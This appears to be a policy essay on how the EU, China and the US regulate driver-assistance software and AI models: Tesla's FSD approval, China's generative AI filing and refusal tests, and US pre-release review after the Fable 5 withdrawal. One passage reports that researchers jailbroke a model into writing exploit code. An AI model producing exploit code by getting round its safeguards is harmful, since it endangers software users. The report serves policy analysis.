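Tesla also pushed the Dutch regulator, RDW, for an easier review, according to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical" and that Tesla's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the agency by whether it met the date. Tesla later disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would not pay until it saw an hour-by-hour account. The following week, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest ways for the agency to reduce its effort. When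 Tesla objected to inspectors travelling to witness tests, RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely.

*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Claims Journal, reports that five experts who read the exchanges were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence. The emails do not show that RDW passed a system it thought unsafe, and inspectors can monitor some tests remotely without harm. But even a foreign applicant has some of the influence that Volkswagen had at home if it chooses its authority and pays that authority's fees.

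Tesla's own figures would not have justified approval. The same investigation found that the company had compared its professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. Tesla's sample was too small to show crash rates, so the company counted behaviours such as honking and sharp braking. All seven safety researchers Reuters consulted said the study gave no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics.

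### What other European states wanted changed

Other regulators raised specific doubts about the system. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a Swedish investigator who was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the car speed, and a Finnish official who questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, agreed that the system often made safer decisions than people, but worried that a driver who has to grab a moving wheel during a sudden mistake will lose time, and that the car might overtake on winding roads where its cameras cannot see far enough.

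The main dispute was about speed. A driver could set the car to exceed the detected limit by up to 50 per cent, which meant driving at up to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla argued that the system sometimes misreads limits and would otherwise drive too slowly, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic. In September 2026 Tesla agreed with the German transport ministry to cut the margin to 10 per cent (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). It also offered to drop the name "Full Self-Driving", which the ministry considered misleading. RDW approved the lower margin in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring.

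RDW had approved the 50 per cent margin in April, so the other states' scrutiny produced a safer product than RDW had required. That is a point in favour of the committee vote, despite the delay.

By mid-October nine states had allowed the system: the Netherlands, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Croatia, Lithuania, Estonia, Slovenia and Slovakia. They make up a third of the member states but only about 14 per cent of the EU's population, so they could not come near the threshold without larger countries. Germany came out in favour in October. France said in July that it would not approve the system as it was, but on 4 December it said that it would vote yes (see Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). With Germany and France, the total is 11 states and about 48 per cent of the population. Tesla would still need at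 least four more states, including one or two large ones such as Italy, Spain or Poland.

The committee may vote on 15 December. *Tesla FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the meeting had moved from 1 to 7 December and then to the 15th. If the Commission formally refuses the exemption, the Dutch approval lapses six months later, although cars already built under it can still go on sale in the states that accepted it. RDW said publicly in November 2025 that the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands even without a majority. That appears to conflict with Article 39 if the Commission refuses, but a vote that falls short of a majority may not count as a refusal.

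### Protection, data, safety or Tesla's own delays

The two timelines ran close together.

| Date | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk predicts approval by year-end | RDW and Tesla begin joint tests |
| February 2025 | Partial release, soon suspended | Tests continue |
| November 2025 | Musk expects full approval in February or March 2026 | RDW expects Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026 |
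| April 2026 | Tesla aims for the third quarter | Dutch approval |
| October 2026 | No date for wider approval | Nine states allow the system; Germany backs it |
| December 2026 | Upgrade reaches newer cars | Committee may vote on the 15th |

A delay measured from Musk's predictions partly reflects his optimism. In November 2025 Tesla publicly gave February 2026 as the date for Dutch approval, and RDW had to explain that February was only when Tesla was expected to prove that the system met the standard. No regulator appears to have promised any of the Chinese dates either. Tesla also caused some of the European delay by disputing the bill and withholding information.

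Data rules can explain part of the Chinese delay but not the European one. Tesla had stored its Chinese data locally since 2021, so storage was probably not the obstacle by 2025. Training the software was harder. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving video abroad and that the United States would not let it do the training in China. Such restrictions may well have made the Chinese version worse and slower to develop, but they would not explain why officials suspended a version that Tesla had already finished.

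European officials' safety doubts look real. Regulators voiced them in private emails, before they knew that journalists would read them, and Tesla's concessions dealt directly with speeding and inattentive drivers. Protectionism explains the objections less well. Finland has no large carmaker, yet its agency raised some of the most detailed concerns. Germany, which has the largest car industry in the EU, supported approval once Tesla lowered the speed margin. Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which also depend heavily on car factories, accepted the Dutch approval early. A minister could still have used safety as a cover, but these countries' positions give little reason to think so.

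China's motives are harder to judge because its regulators published no comparable reasons. They had reason to be cautious about other carmakers as well as Tesla. After a crash in March 2025 killed three people in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, officials told all carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving. The demand that Tesla rename its product fits that policy, and German officials objected to the same name.

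But China treated Tesla differently from domestic rivals, as we would expect if it were protecting them. Chinese brands expanded their city driving functions while Tesla waited for approval, and officials have not explained what made Tesla's system more dangerous than theirs. China had also favoured its own battery makers through a list of approved suppliers. On the other hand, the founder of Xpeng and the chief executive of Momenta said they would welcome Tesla's system because it would stimulate competition, though saying so carried little risk for them. Officials also have a reason to want Tesla to do well, since it makes cars in Shanghai and employs many people there. The evidence gives more reason to suspect protection in China than in Europe, but it is inconclusive without application dates and test results for Tesla and its rivals.

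### Chinese permits and the American software ban

China has also begun to approve cars at Level 3 (conditional automation), which drive themselves in set conditions and let the driver stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. In December 2025 the industry ministry issued the first permits, for a Changan model at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing and a BAIC Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Both makers are Chinese state-owned companies.

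Officials had selected nine groups for the pilot programme in 2024, all led by Chinese companies. The narrow limits on speed and location seem to reflect real caution about a new technology. But the selection also gives participants an advantage, because they learn what officials will accept while their competitors wait. Tesla's absence is not evidence that officials rejected it, because it was selling only a supervised system in China.

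The United States has no approval procedure for supervised driving software, so Tesla did not need permission to release FSD there. But the government does restrict software by origin. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the sale of passenger cars whose automated-driving or communications software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. A ban on the related hardware follows for model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

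The department was concerned that such cars have cameras and microphones and hold location data, and that a hostile government might collect the data or disable the cars remotely. The ban fits that danger better than the router rules fit theirs, because it depends on who controls the software, not on where the factory is. It also protects American carmakers from their strongest potential competitors, though a 100 per cent tariff had already kept out nearly all Chinese electric cars.

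The rule discriminates openly, and the department has discretion over exceptions. A company can apply for a specific authorization, which the department considers case by case and can grant with conditions. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, told the department that the proposed rule would effectively bar it from selling cars in the United States, including those it built in South Carolina. To sell there, a company in that position has to persuade officials that it poses no "undue or unacceptable" risk.

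## China's registration of generative AI services

Unlike the American rule on connected cars, China's main rule on generative AI does not exclude software based on who controls it, and foreign companies apply through the same offices as Chinese ones. Yet Apple, Samsung, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz have all turned to Chinese models for AI features they offer in mainland China. The procedure gives them a strong reason to do so, because it is fairly easy for products built on a model that officials have already cleared and hard for everything else.

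### What the Interim Measures require

The legal basis for registration is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in English from AGORA), which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop a model without releasing it or use one only internally.

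Most of the officials' discretion comes from two vague phrases. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that damages the national image. A chatbot's accurate answer about a bank failure might or might not do that, depending on who reads it. Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Those words suggest social networks, but officials have applied them far more widely. Sabio, in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, lists a dictionary, a hospital's wellbeing app and an assistant from the appliance maker Gree among the products that registered in May and June 2026. (Sabio's employer, AppInChina, sells help with such approvals.)

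The Measures also set no deadline for reviewing a model, although the same regulator already had one for algorithm filings. Under rules from 2022, companies must file their algorithms, and officials have 30 working days to accept a complete file or tell the company that something is missing and why.

### Questions a model must answer and refuse

A company begins by testing its own model against security requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard with much the same tests followed in November 2025. The company must sample its sources of training data and discard any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

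The company then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, disclosure of commercial secrets and unreliable medical advice. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a draw of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without these questions, a company could pass with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

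The thresholds are exact, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 of a model's 1,000 answers, giving it a score of 92 per cent. If a stricter official rejects 21 more, the score falls to 89.9 per cent and the model fails. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about politically sensitive answers, so the thresholds limit discretion less than they appear to.

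### Two levels of review

For a full filing, the company sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration its own assessment, the question bank, the keyword list, its user agreement and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. The national office then conducts its own review. Officials at either level can ask for changes, and each round of changes lengthens the wait.

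Applicants do not see the questions that officials use. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt for no clear reason. It asked other companies what might have gone wrong, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The secrecy hurts Chinese firms too, though a Hangzhou company can probably ask around more easily than a foreign one.

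Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analyses more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and estimates that review usually takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for an application that uses someone else's model. If a product's earning power halves every six months, a two-month delay costs it 21 per cent of lifetime sales and a five-month delay 44 per cent.

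Chinese developers seem to bear this burden only once. Qian found that the registry lists model families, not versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Developers almost never file again when they release an improved model. The regulator's November 2026 notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), supports this. It records a change to the details of only one filed service in September and October, when more than 1,100 were on the list.

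A successful applicant gets a filing number, which it must display to users together with the model's name. The regulator publishes lists of approved services and the company that filed each one. It does not publish refusals, pending applications or application dates. Outsiders can therefore count the approved services, but cannot calculate a pass rate or compare how long companies waited.

### The easier route

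A company needs a full filing if it offers the public a model that it has built, modified or runs itself. If its product calls a model that someone else has filed, it needs only registration with the local office. Sabio says officials reviewing a registration look mainly at the application, its filters and its data handling, and normally do not review the model's training again. Registration can still take several weeks to several months, and it has no uniform national deadline or checklist either. Local officials also have some say over which route applies. For example, if an application supplies an unchanged filed model with documents from its own knowledge base, Sabio advises the company to ask the local office before relying on registration.

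The filing rules steer foreign firms toward models already filed in China. Suppose a Danish toy maker wants a talking character in its Chinese app. If it uses Alibaba's Qwen, it gives the local office Qwen's filing number, its contract with Alibaba and a description of its own safeguards. If it uses a model from a French developer that has never filed in China, it needs a full filing, and officials will want evidence about the training data that only the developer has. The developer would have to share that evidence for a single customer, and its data would probably include a lot of text that Chinese officials consider illegal.

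The hypothetical toy maker would face a real obstacle. The February 2024 requirements obliged any company building a service on a third party's foundation model to use one that had been filed. According to Sabio, an application that calls an unfiled overseas model cannot ordinarily use the registration route, even if a Chinese company operates it. The rule treats Chinese and foreign app makers alike, but it directs the business of both to developers on the filed list, nearly all of which are Chinese.

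Registered applications bring a lot of business to the developers of filed models. By 31 October 2026, 955 applications had registered, up from 598 at the end of June, and each by definition calls a filed model. Most of them would probably have used a Chinese model even without the rule, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China and China's internet controls block many foreign sites.

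### How many services have passed

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025. It accepted almost 500 more in the first ten months of 2026. The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, Sina, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the regulator's November notice.

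| Period in 2026 | New filings | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 796 |
| March–April | 72 | 868 |
| May–June | 120 | 988 |
| July–August | 124 | 1,112 |
| September–October | 133 | 1,245 |

Filing has become routine for Chinese companies, but the totals overstate how many serious models China has. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $715,000) per filing, and that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some cities also cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. Qian warns that some companies may be filing to get these incentives.

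The rewards also openly tie industrial policy to approval, since a company that passes gets cash as well as permission. The provincial office that first reviews the file works alongside a local government that may want more services registered.

### Foreign firms with Chinese models

Samsung took the easier option early. Its phones use Google's Gemini in most countries, but in January 2024 it launched the Galaxy S24 in China with AI features from Baidu. Tesla's in-car assistant uses Grok, from Elon Musk's own AI company, in the United States, but Tesla announced in 2025 that the assistant would use DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao in China. Tesla's use of Chinese models despite Musk's ownership of a competing one suggests how unattractive the alternative is.

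Mercedes-Benz has an approved model for the assistant in its Chinese cars, but it runs on ByteDance's technology, while the company's cars elsewhere use models from Google and Microsoft. A foreign company's name on the list therefore does not show that officials have approved a foreign model. Qian also found a few foreign companies in the registry, including Tesla, but the records identify who filed a service, not who trained its model.

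### Apple's wait

Apple was already looking for a Chinese partner when it first showed Apple Intelligence in June 2024. According to 可 (2026), in *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*, Apple held talks with Baidu in March 2024, had been in contact with Baidu, Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan by June, and reportedly reached a deal with Baidu in December. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said publicly that Apple had chosen Alibaba, explaining that Apple needed a local partner to support AI services on its phones.

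Apple may have seen the advantage of a Chinese partner for itself, but a senior Chinese official had also told the Financial Times in November 2024 that foreign companies would face a long and difficult approval process unless they worked with local groups. No statute contains that condition. Of the evidence on how officials treat foreign applicants, this remark comes closest to a stated preference for Chinese partners.

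Apple was under pressure from the Chinese government to take a Chinese partner, but having one did not lead to quick approval. In June 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the application by Apple and Alibaba had stalled at the Cyberspace Administration, and linked the delay to the trade dispute between China and the United States. President Trump had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods that spring. The New York Times had reported in May that the White House and members of Congress were also questioning Apple about the partnership, because they feared it would help Alibaba improve its AI.

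Apple's filing number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, may also indicate how long the review took. Its first eight digits look like the date 16 June 2025. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, dates the filing to 8 July 2026. If officials assigned the number when they accepted Apple's application, the review took almost thirteen months, compared with the two to five that Qian considers typical. The regulator has not explained the digits, so this is only a guess, though it fits the report that an application was pending in June 2025. The digits in Qwen's number, 20230901, read as a date, fall within two weeks of Alibaba opening Qwen to the public. They seem to mark the end of that review rather than its start, which makes the gap in Apple's case harder to interpret.

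The regulator's list of 15 July 2026, which cleared Apple, Samsung and five Chinese phone makers, was the first it had published for models that run on phones, according to 财新网's *Apple智能等7款手机端侧模型完成备案 阿里千问将集成至国行苹果终端* (2026). Sina reported that all seven filings were dated that month.

This batch suggests an innocent explanation for some of the wait. Officials may have needed time to decide how to review a model that runs on the customer's phone, where the company cannot filter every answer on its servers, and may then have cleared every brand at once. The new category affected Apple's rivals less because they had already offered AI features in China for well over a year, and the delay in their paperwork did not hold up their products.

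Apple's features still did not go on sale, because the phones also needed a network access licence, the approval that had delayed the iPhone 6 in 2014. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Apple renewed the licence for its first folding phone on 29 September, and that the updated record includes the filing numbers of the models on the device. In October Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, announced a test version with translation, writing tools and image cleanup. It did not include the AI version of Siri.

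The July filing also covered only phones. 李 (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, points out that the list tied each of the seven models to one brand of phone. Apple had to extend its filing to tablets and laptops, and did so by 9 November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026). Four months is not long compared with the first approval. But a Chinese developer can usually replace its whole model without a new filing, while Apple needed one to offer the same service on tablets and laptops. The restriction by device may apply to every phone maker's on-device model, in which case it does not single out Apple.

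About thirty months passed between Apple's first demonstration and the public launch it planned for December 2026. Apple was responsible for the first nine or ten, because it did not release the features in Simplified Chinese anywhere until the spring of 2025. It spent the last five, after the filing, testing and obtaining licences. For the roughly fifteen months in between, Apple had a Chinese-language product and a Chinese partner but no approval.

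### Has China cleared a foreign-developed model?

Apple's filing may be the first. An application that merely called Qwen would have needed only registration, but Apple's Shanghai subsidiary made a full filing in its own name. The folding iPhone's licence lists that filing separately from two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Wanxiang. This suggests that Apple runs its own model on the phone. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple planned to use its own on-device models in China, with Alibaba's software filtering their output.

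A company also needs a full filing if it modifies someone else's model or runs an open one independently, so Apple could also have filed an adapted Chinese model, as Mercedes-Benz appears to have done. The same uncertainty applies to Samsung's filing. Neither the regulator nor Apple has identified who trained the model filed under Apple's number.

Baidu's number is not on the licence. Apple left the new Siri out of the first release, so the absence is consistent with 可's report, from an unnamed source, that Baidu is working on AI search and Siri.

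None of the chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have been filed. This is poor evidence of discrimination, because the three companies don't offer their chatbots in mainland China and may never have applied. To file, some of them would also have to train a model to refuse political questions, which they might not be willing to do.

### Censorship, protection or support

Censorship best explains the design of the procedure. Officials concentrate on a test of political speech, and some Chinese companies fail it at first. The Interim Measures also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, because such models cannot influence public opinion. A government that mainly wanted to protect its AI developers would have covered business software, where customers pay well and stay for years. If censorship is the main aim, protection is a by-product, since a foreign developer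 must do more to meet Chinese political requirements than a Chinese developer that planned for them from the start.

The rule that services must build on a filed model helps censors, who can concentrate on about a thousand models and need not examine the training behind every application. It also brings customers to Chinese developers. That by-product can become a purpose once officials notice it, and they have had no reason to replace the rule with one less favourable to those developers. They could have allowed an application to call an unfiled foreign model if it filtered every answer through a filed Chinese system. That would have controlled what users read nearly as well, though perhaps with more risk, since filters fail.

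Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China's AI rules give the public little real protection and mostly tell industry that the government wants AI to grow. This is almost the opposite of the argument made by critics who describe the rules as a burden. The history of the Measures partly supports her view. The April 2023 draft would have required AI output to be true and accurate and given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and drops the three-month limit. Zhang expects this leniency to help Chinese firms in the short term, at the risk of accidents later.

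The registry also supports Zhang's argument. Private companies file most of the models, according to Qian, while the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom had three and five. The regulator therefore does not seem to be holding back private firms to favour state-owned ones. Companies sell improved versions without a new filing, and cities reward companies that pass. The months that companies spend on the political tests fit Zhang's argument less well. The regime is probably strict about what a chatbot can say about the Communist Party and relaxed about most other risks, so it can both censor chatbots and support the industry.

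Lenient treatment of Chinese firms is unfair to foreign firms only if officials deny them the same leniency. The filing totals do not show whether officials do this, because they include only successful filings. Samsung's case is more informative, because officials let the Galaxy S24 go on sale in January 2024 with Baidu's technology. This suggests they were not trying to protect Chinese phone makers from foreign AI phones in general. Apple, which had also found a Chinese partner, waited until July 2026.

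Three differences between Apple and Samsung could explain the delay to Apple's application. Apple is American and its application was pending during a trade war, so the delay may have been a penalty or a bargaining chip. Apple also competes more directly with Huawei, because it sells far more high-end phones in China than Samsung does, so the delay may have been meant to protect Huawei. Finally, Apple apparently wanted to run its own model, and the regulator may have been exercising ordinary caution. Reports about the trade dispute favour the first explanation, although they rely on unnamed sources. The regulator could help to distinguish between these explanations by publishing when each company applied and what changes it asked each to make.

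## The United States' review of frontier models before release

No American statute requires a developer to get federal approval before it releases an AI model, and President Trump said in his executive order of 2 June 2026 that he was not creating such a requirement. Yet by the end of that month his administration had forced one developer to switch off its two newest models and had vetted another developer's first customers. Both developers were American, so the episode is more relevant to officials' power to choose among domestic firms than to protection against foreign competitors.

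### The text of Executive Order 14409

The order applies to AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, which it calls "covered frontier models". It told the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design the benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold. Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so its staff are well placed to judge a hacking tool, but the agency may also want to use one. A top NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and its deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

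The rest of the scheme is optional for developers. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It may also work with officials to select the "trusted partners". The stated aims of early access are secure innovation and better cyber defence of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these tools.

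The 30-day limit covers only the period before the planned release to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners before its public release. If a developer gave the government its model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, and the public could still be waiting in September without anyone having broken the limit.

The order's denial of any licensing is also narrow, providing that nothing in "this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials can still restrict a model under a law that Congress passed for another purpose, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers. Developers also cannot enforce the order's limits in court.

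Joining has a drawback even if the review goes well. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming (attacks by testers to find a system's weaknesses). It also sees a risk that the review will miss dangerous models if major developers stay away.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

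Anthropic, a leading American developer, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the directive could cover employees there. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both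 models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

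Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic stands to gain from this result, but the officials who had Amazon's report could have repeated the test.

Eighteen days of private talks followed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

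Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep its commitments, so this was in effect conditional approval. The commitments at least relate to the danger that officials cited, unlike the factory plans that router makers must submit.

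### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, after previewing it with officials for about a month. Instead, it launched the model with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to the process becoming a long-term default but accepted it as the best route to a broad release.

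The administration cleared OpenAI for that release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with officials before launch | Testing in the preceding weeks | Previews for about a month |
| Government's step | Directive, three days after launch | Request, before launch |
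| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 companies |
| Time until clearance | 18 days | 12 days |

If a model's earning power halves every six months, an 18-day shutdown costs about 7 per cent of its lifetime sales and a 12-day delay about 4 per cent. Those are modest losses, and OpenAI's was smaller because some customers were already using the model.

Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI, and it had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since February. However, timing explains much of the difference in treatment. Officials can ask a company to hold back an unreleased model, but they have to recall one that is already on sale. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials who only wanted to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense would have had no reason to delay GPT-5.6. The strongest evidence against an even-handed review is that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout,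 although by Anthropic's account it could do what had alarmed officials about Fable.

### A finished framework that few people have read

The administration completed its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared responsibility for dealing with the industry, so a developer with a problem might have to persuade three offices.

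The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three people familiar with the policy described the exemption to POLITICO and said the review would concentrate on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and it still had not by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders were therefore unsure which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

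The secrecy has drawn complaints from both left and right. More than two dozen groups signed a September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking President Trump to release the framework, though they accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of it for national security. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document under the Freedom of Information Act.

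The reported exemption weakens part of this argument, because a developer of open models has less need for a rulebook that does not apply to it. But the exemption is unpublished, and 高's sources said it applies only for now. A small developer of closed models has a stronger complaint because, unlike its larger competitors, it cannot plan a launch around a procedure it has not read.

Officials may have exempted open models because they are not yet as capable as the best closed ones. The exemption is still a little odd on security grounds, since a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded. It helps companies that favour open models, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also helps Chinese developers, many of which release open models, so the administration probably did not intend the review to shield American AI from Chinese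 competition.

### How the voluntary scheme becomes binding

Companies can decline the review, but they must comply with export-control directives. A developer deciding whether to participate therefore has to weigh the burden of the review against what officials might do if it refuses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would earn $1 billion over its life and that its earning power halves every six months. A 30-day review would cost the developer about $110 million if it had to sit idle, and a six-month ban would cost it $500 million. The developer should accept the review if refusing would raise the chance of such a ban by more than 22 percentage points. If it can finish its own testing during the same month, the review costs much less, and even a small increase in the chance of a ban is reason enough to accept.

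The developer also has to guess how likely a ban is, because officials have not published what would lead them to impose one, and a cautious company will guess high. Anthropic had particular reason to be cautious. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could ban.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the White House was in effect running a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national security risk. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that the administration needs only one power to hold over a company, such as export controls or a supply-chain designation.

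Londoño concludes that companies that do not submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case does not quite support this, because Anthropic had submitted. The company says it worked with the US government and others on thousands of hours of testing in the weeks before launch. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, Anthropic instead resisted a request to pull Fable off the market. If so, the threat of retaliation is broader than Londoño suggests, and officials can use it to back any request, including ones the executive order does not mention.

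None of this violated the text of the order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of the order's sentence on licensing, but the Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order did not change. Companies deciding whether to cooperate will pay more attention to the directive than to the order's wording on licensing.

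### Who gets a model first

Early access to a model that finds software flaws lets a company repair its systems before attackers have the same tool. It is also commercially valuable. Suppose two American security firms are competing to test a bank's systems, and officials accept only one of them as a trusted partner. That firm can find flaws that the other misses, and the bank may sign a multi-year contract with it before the other firm gets the model.

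An official who selects partners therefore gives some of the developer's customers an advantage over others, even if the aim is only to protect hospitals and power grids. The government's choices in June also favoured American customers over foreign ones. The organisations that regained Mythos on 26 June were all American, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore access for the international partners in its security programme. Officials who feared that foreign intelligence services might get the model had a reason to restore American access first, but a British bank lost weeks of protection regardless.

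The Center for American Progress imagines much worse uses of the power. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access and refuse the Democratic one, or approve a developer in which the president's family had invested while holding back its competitor. The Center does not claim that either has happened. Outsiders would struggle to check, because they would need to know which organisations officials turned down as well as which they approved.

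### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The clearest evidence that officials wanted to punish an American AI company comes from the supply-chain risk designation, which does not control the release of models. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might spy on it or sabotage its systems. Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court that the label is typically reserved for companies from countries that the United States regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

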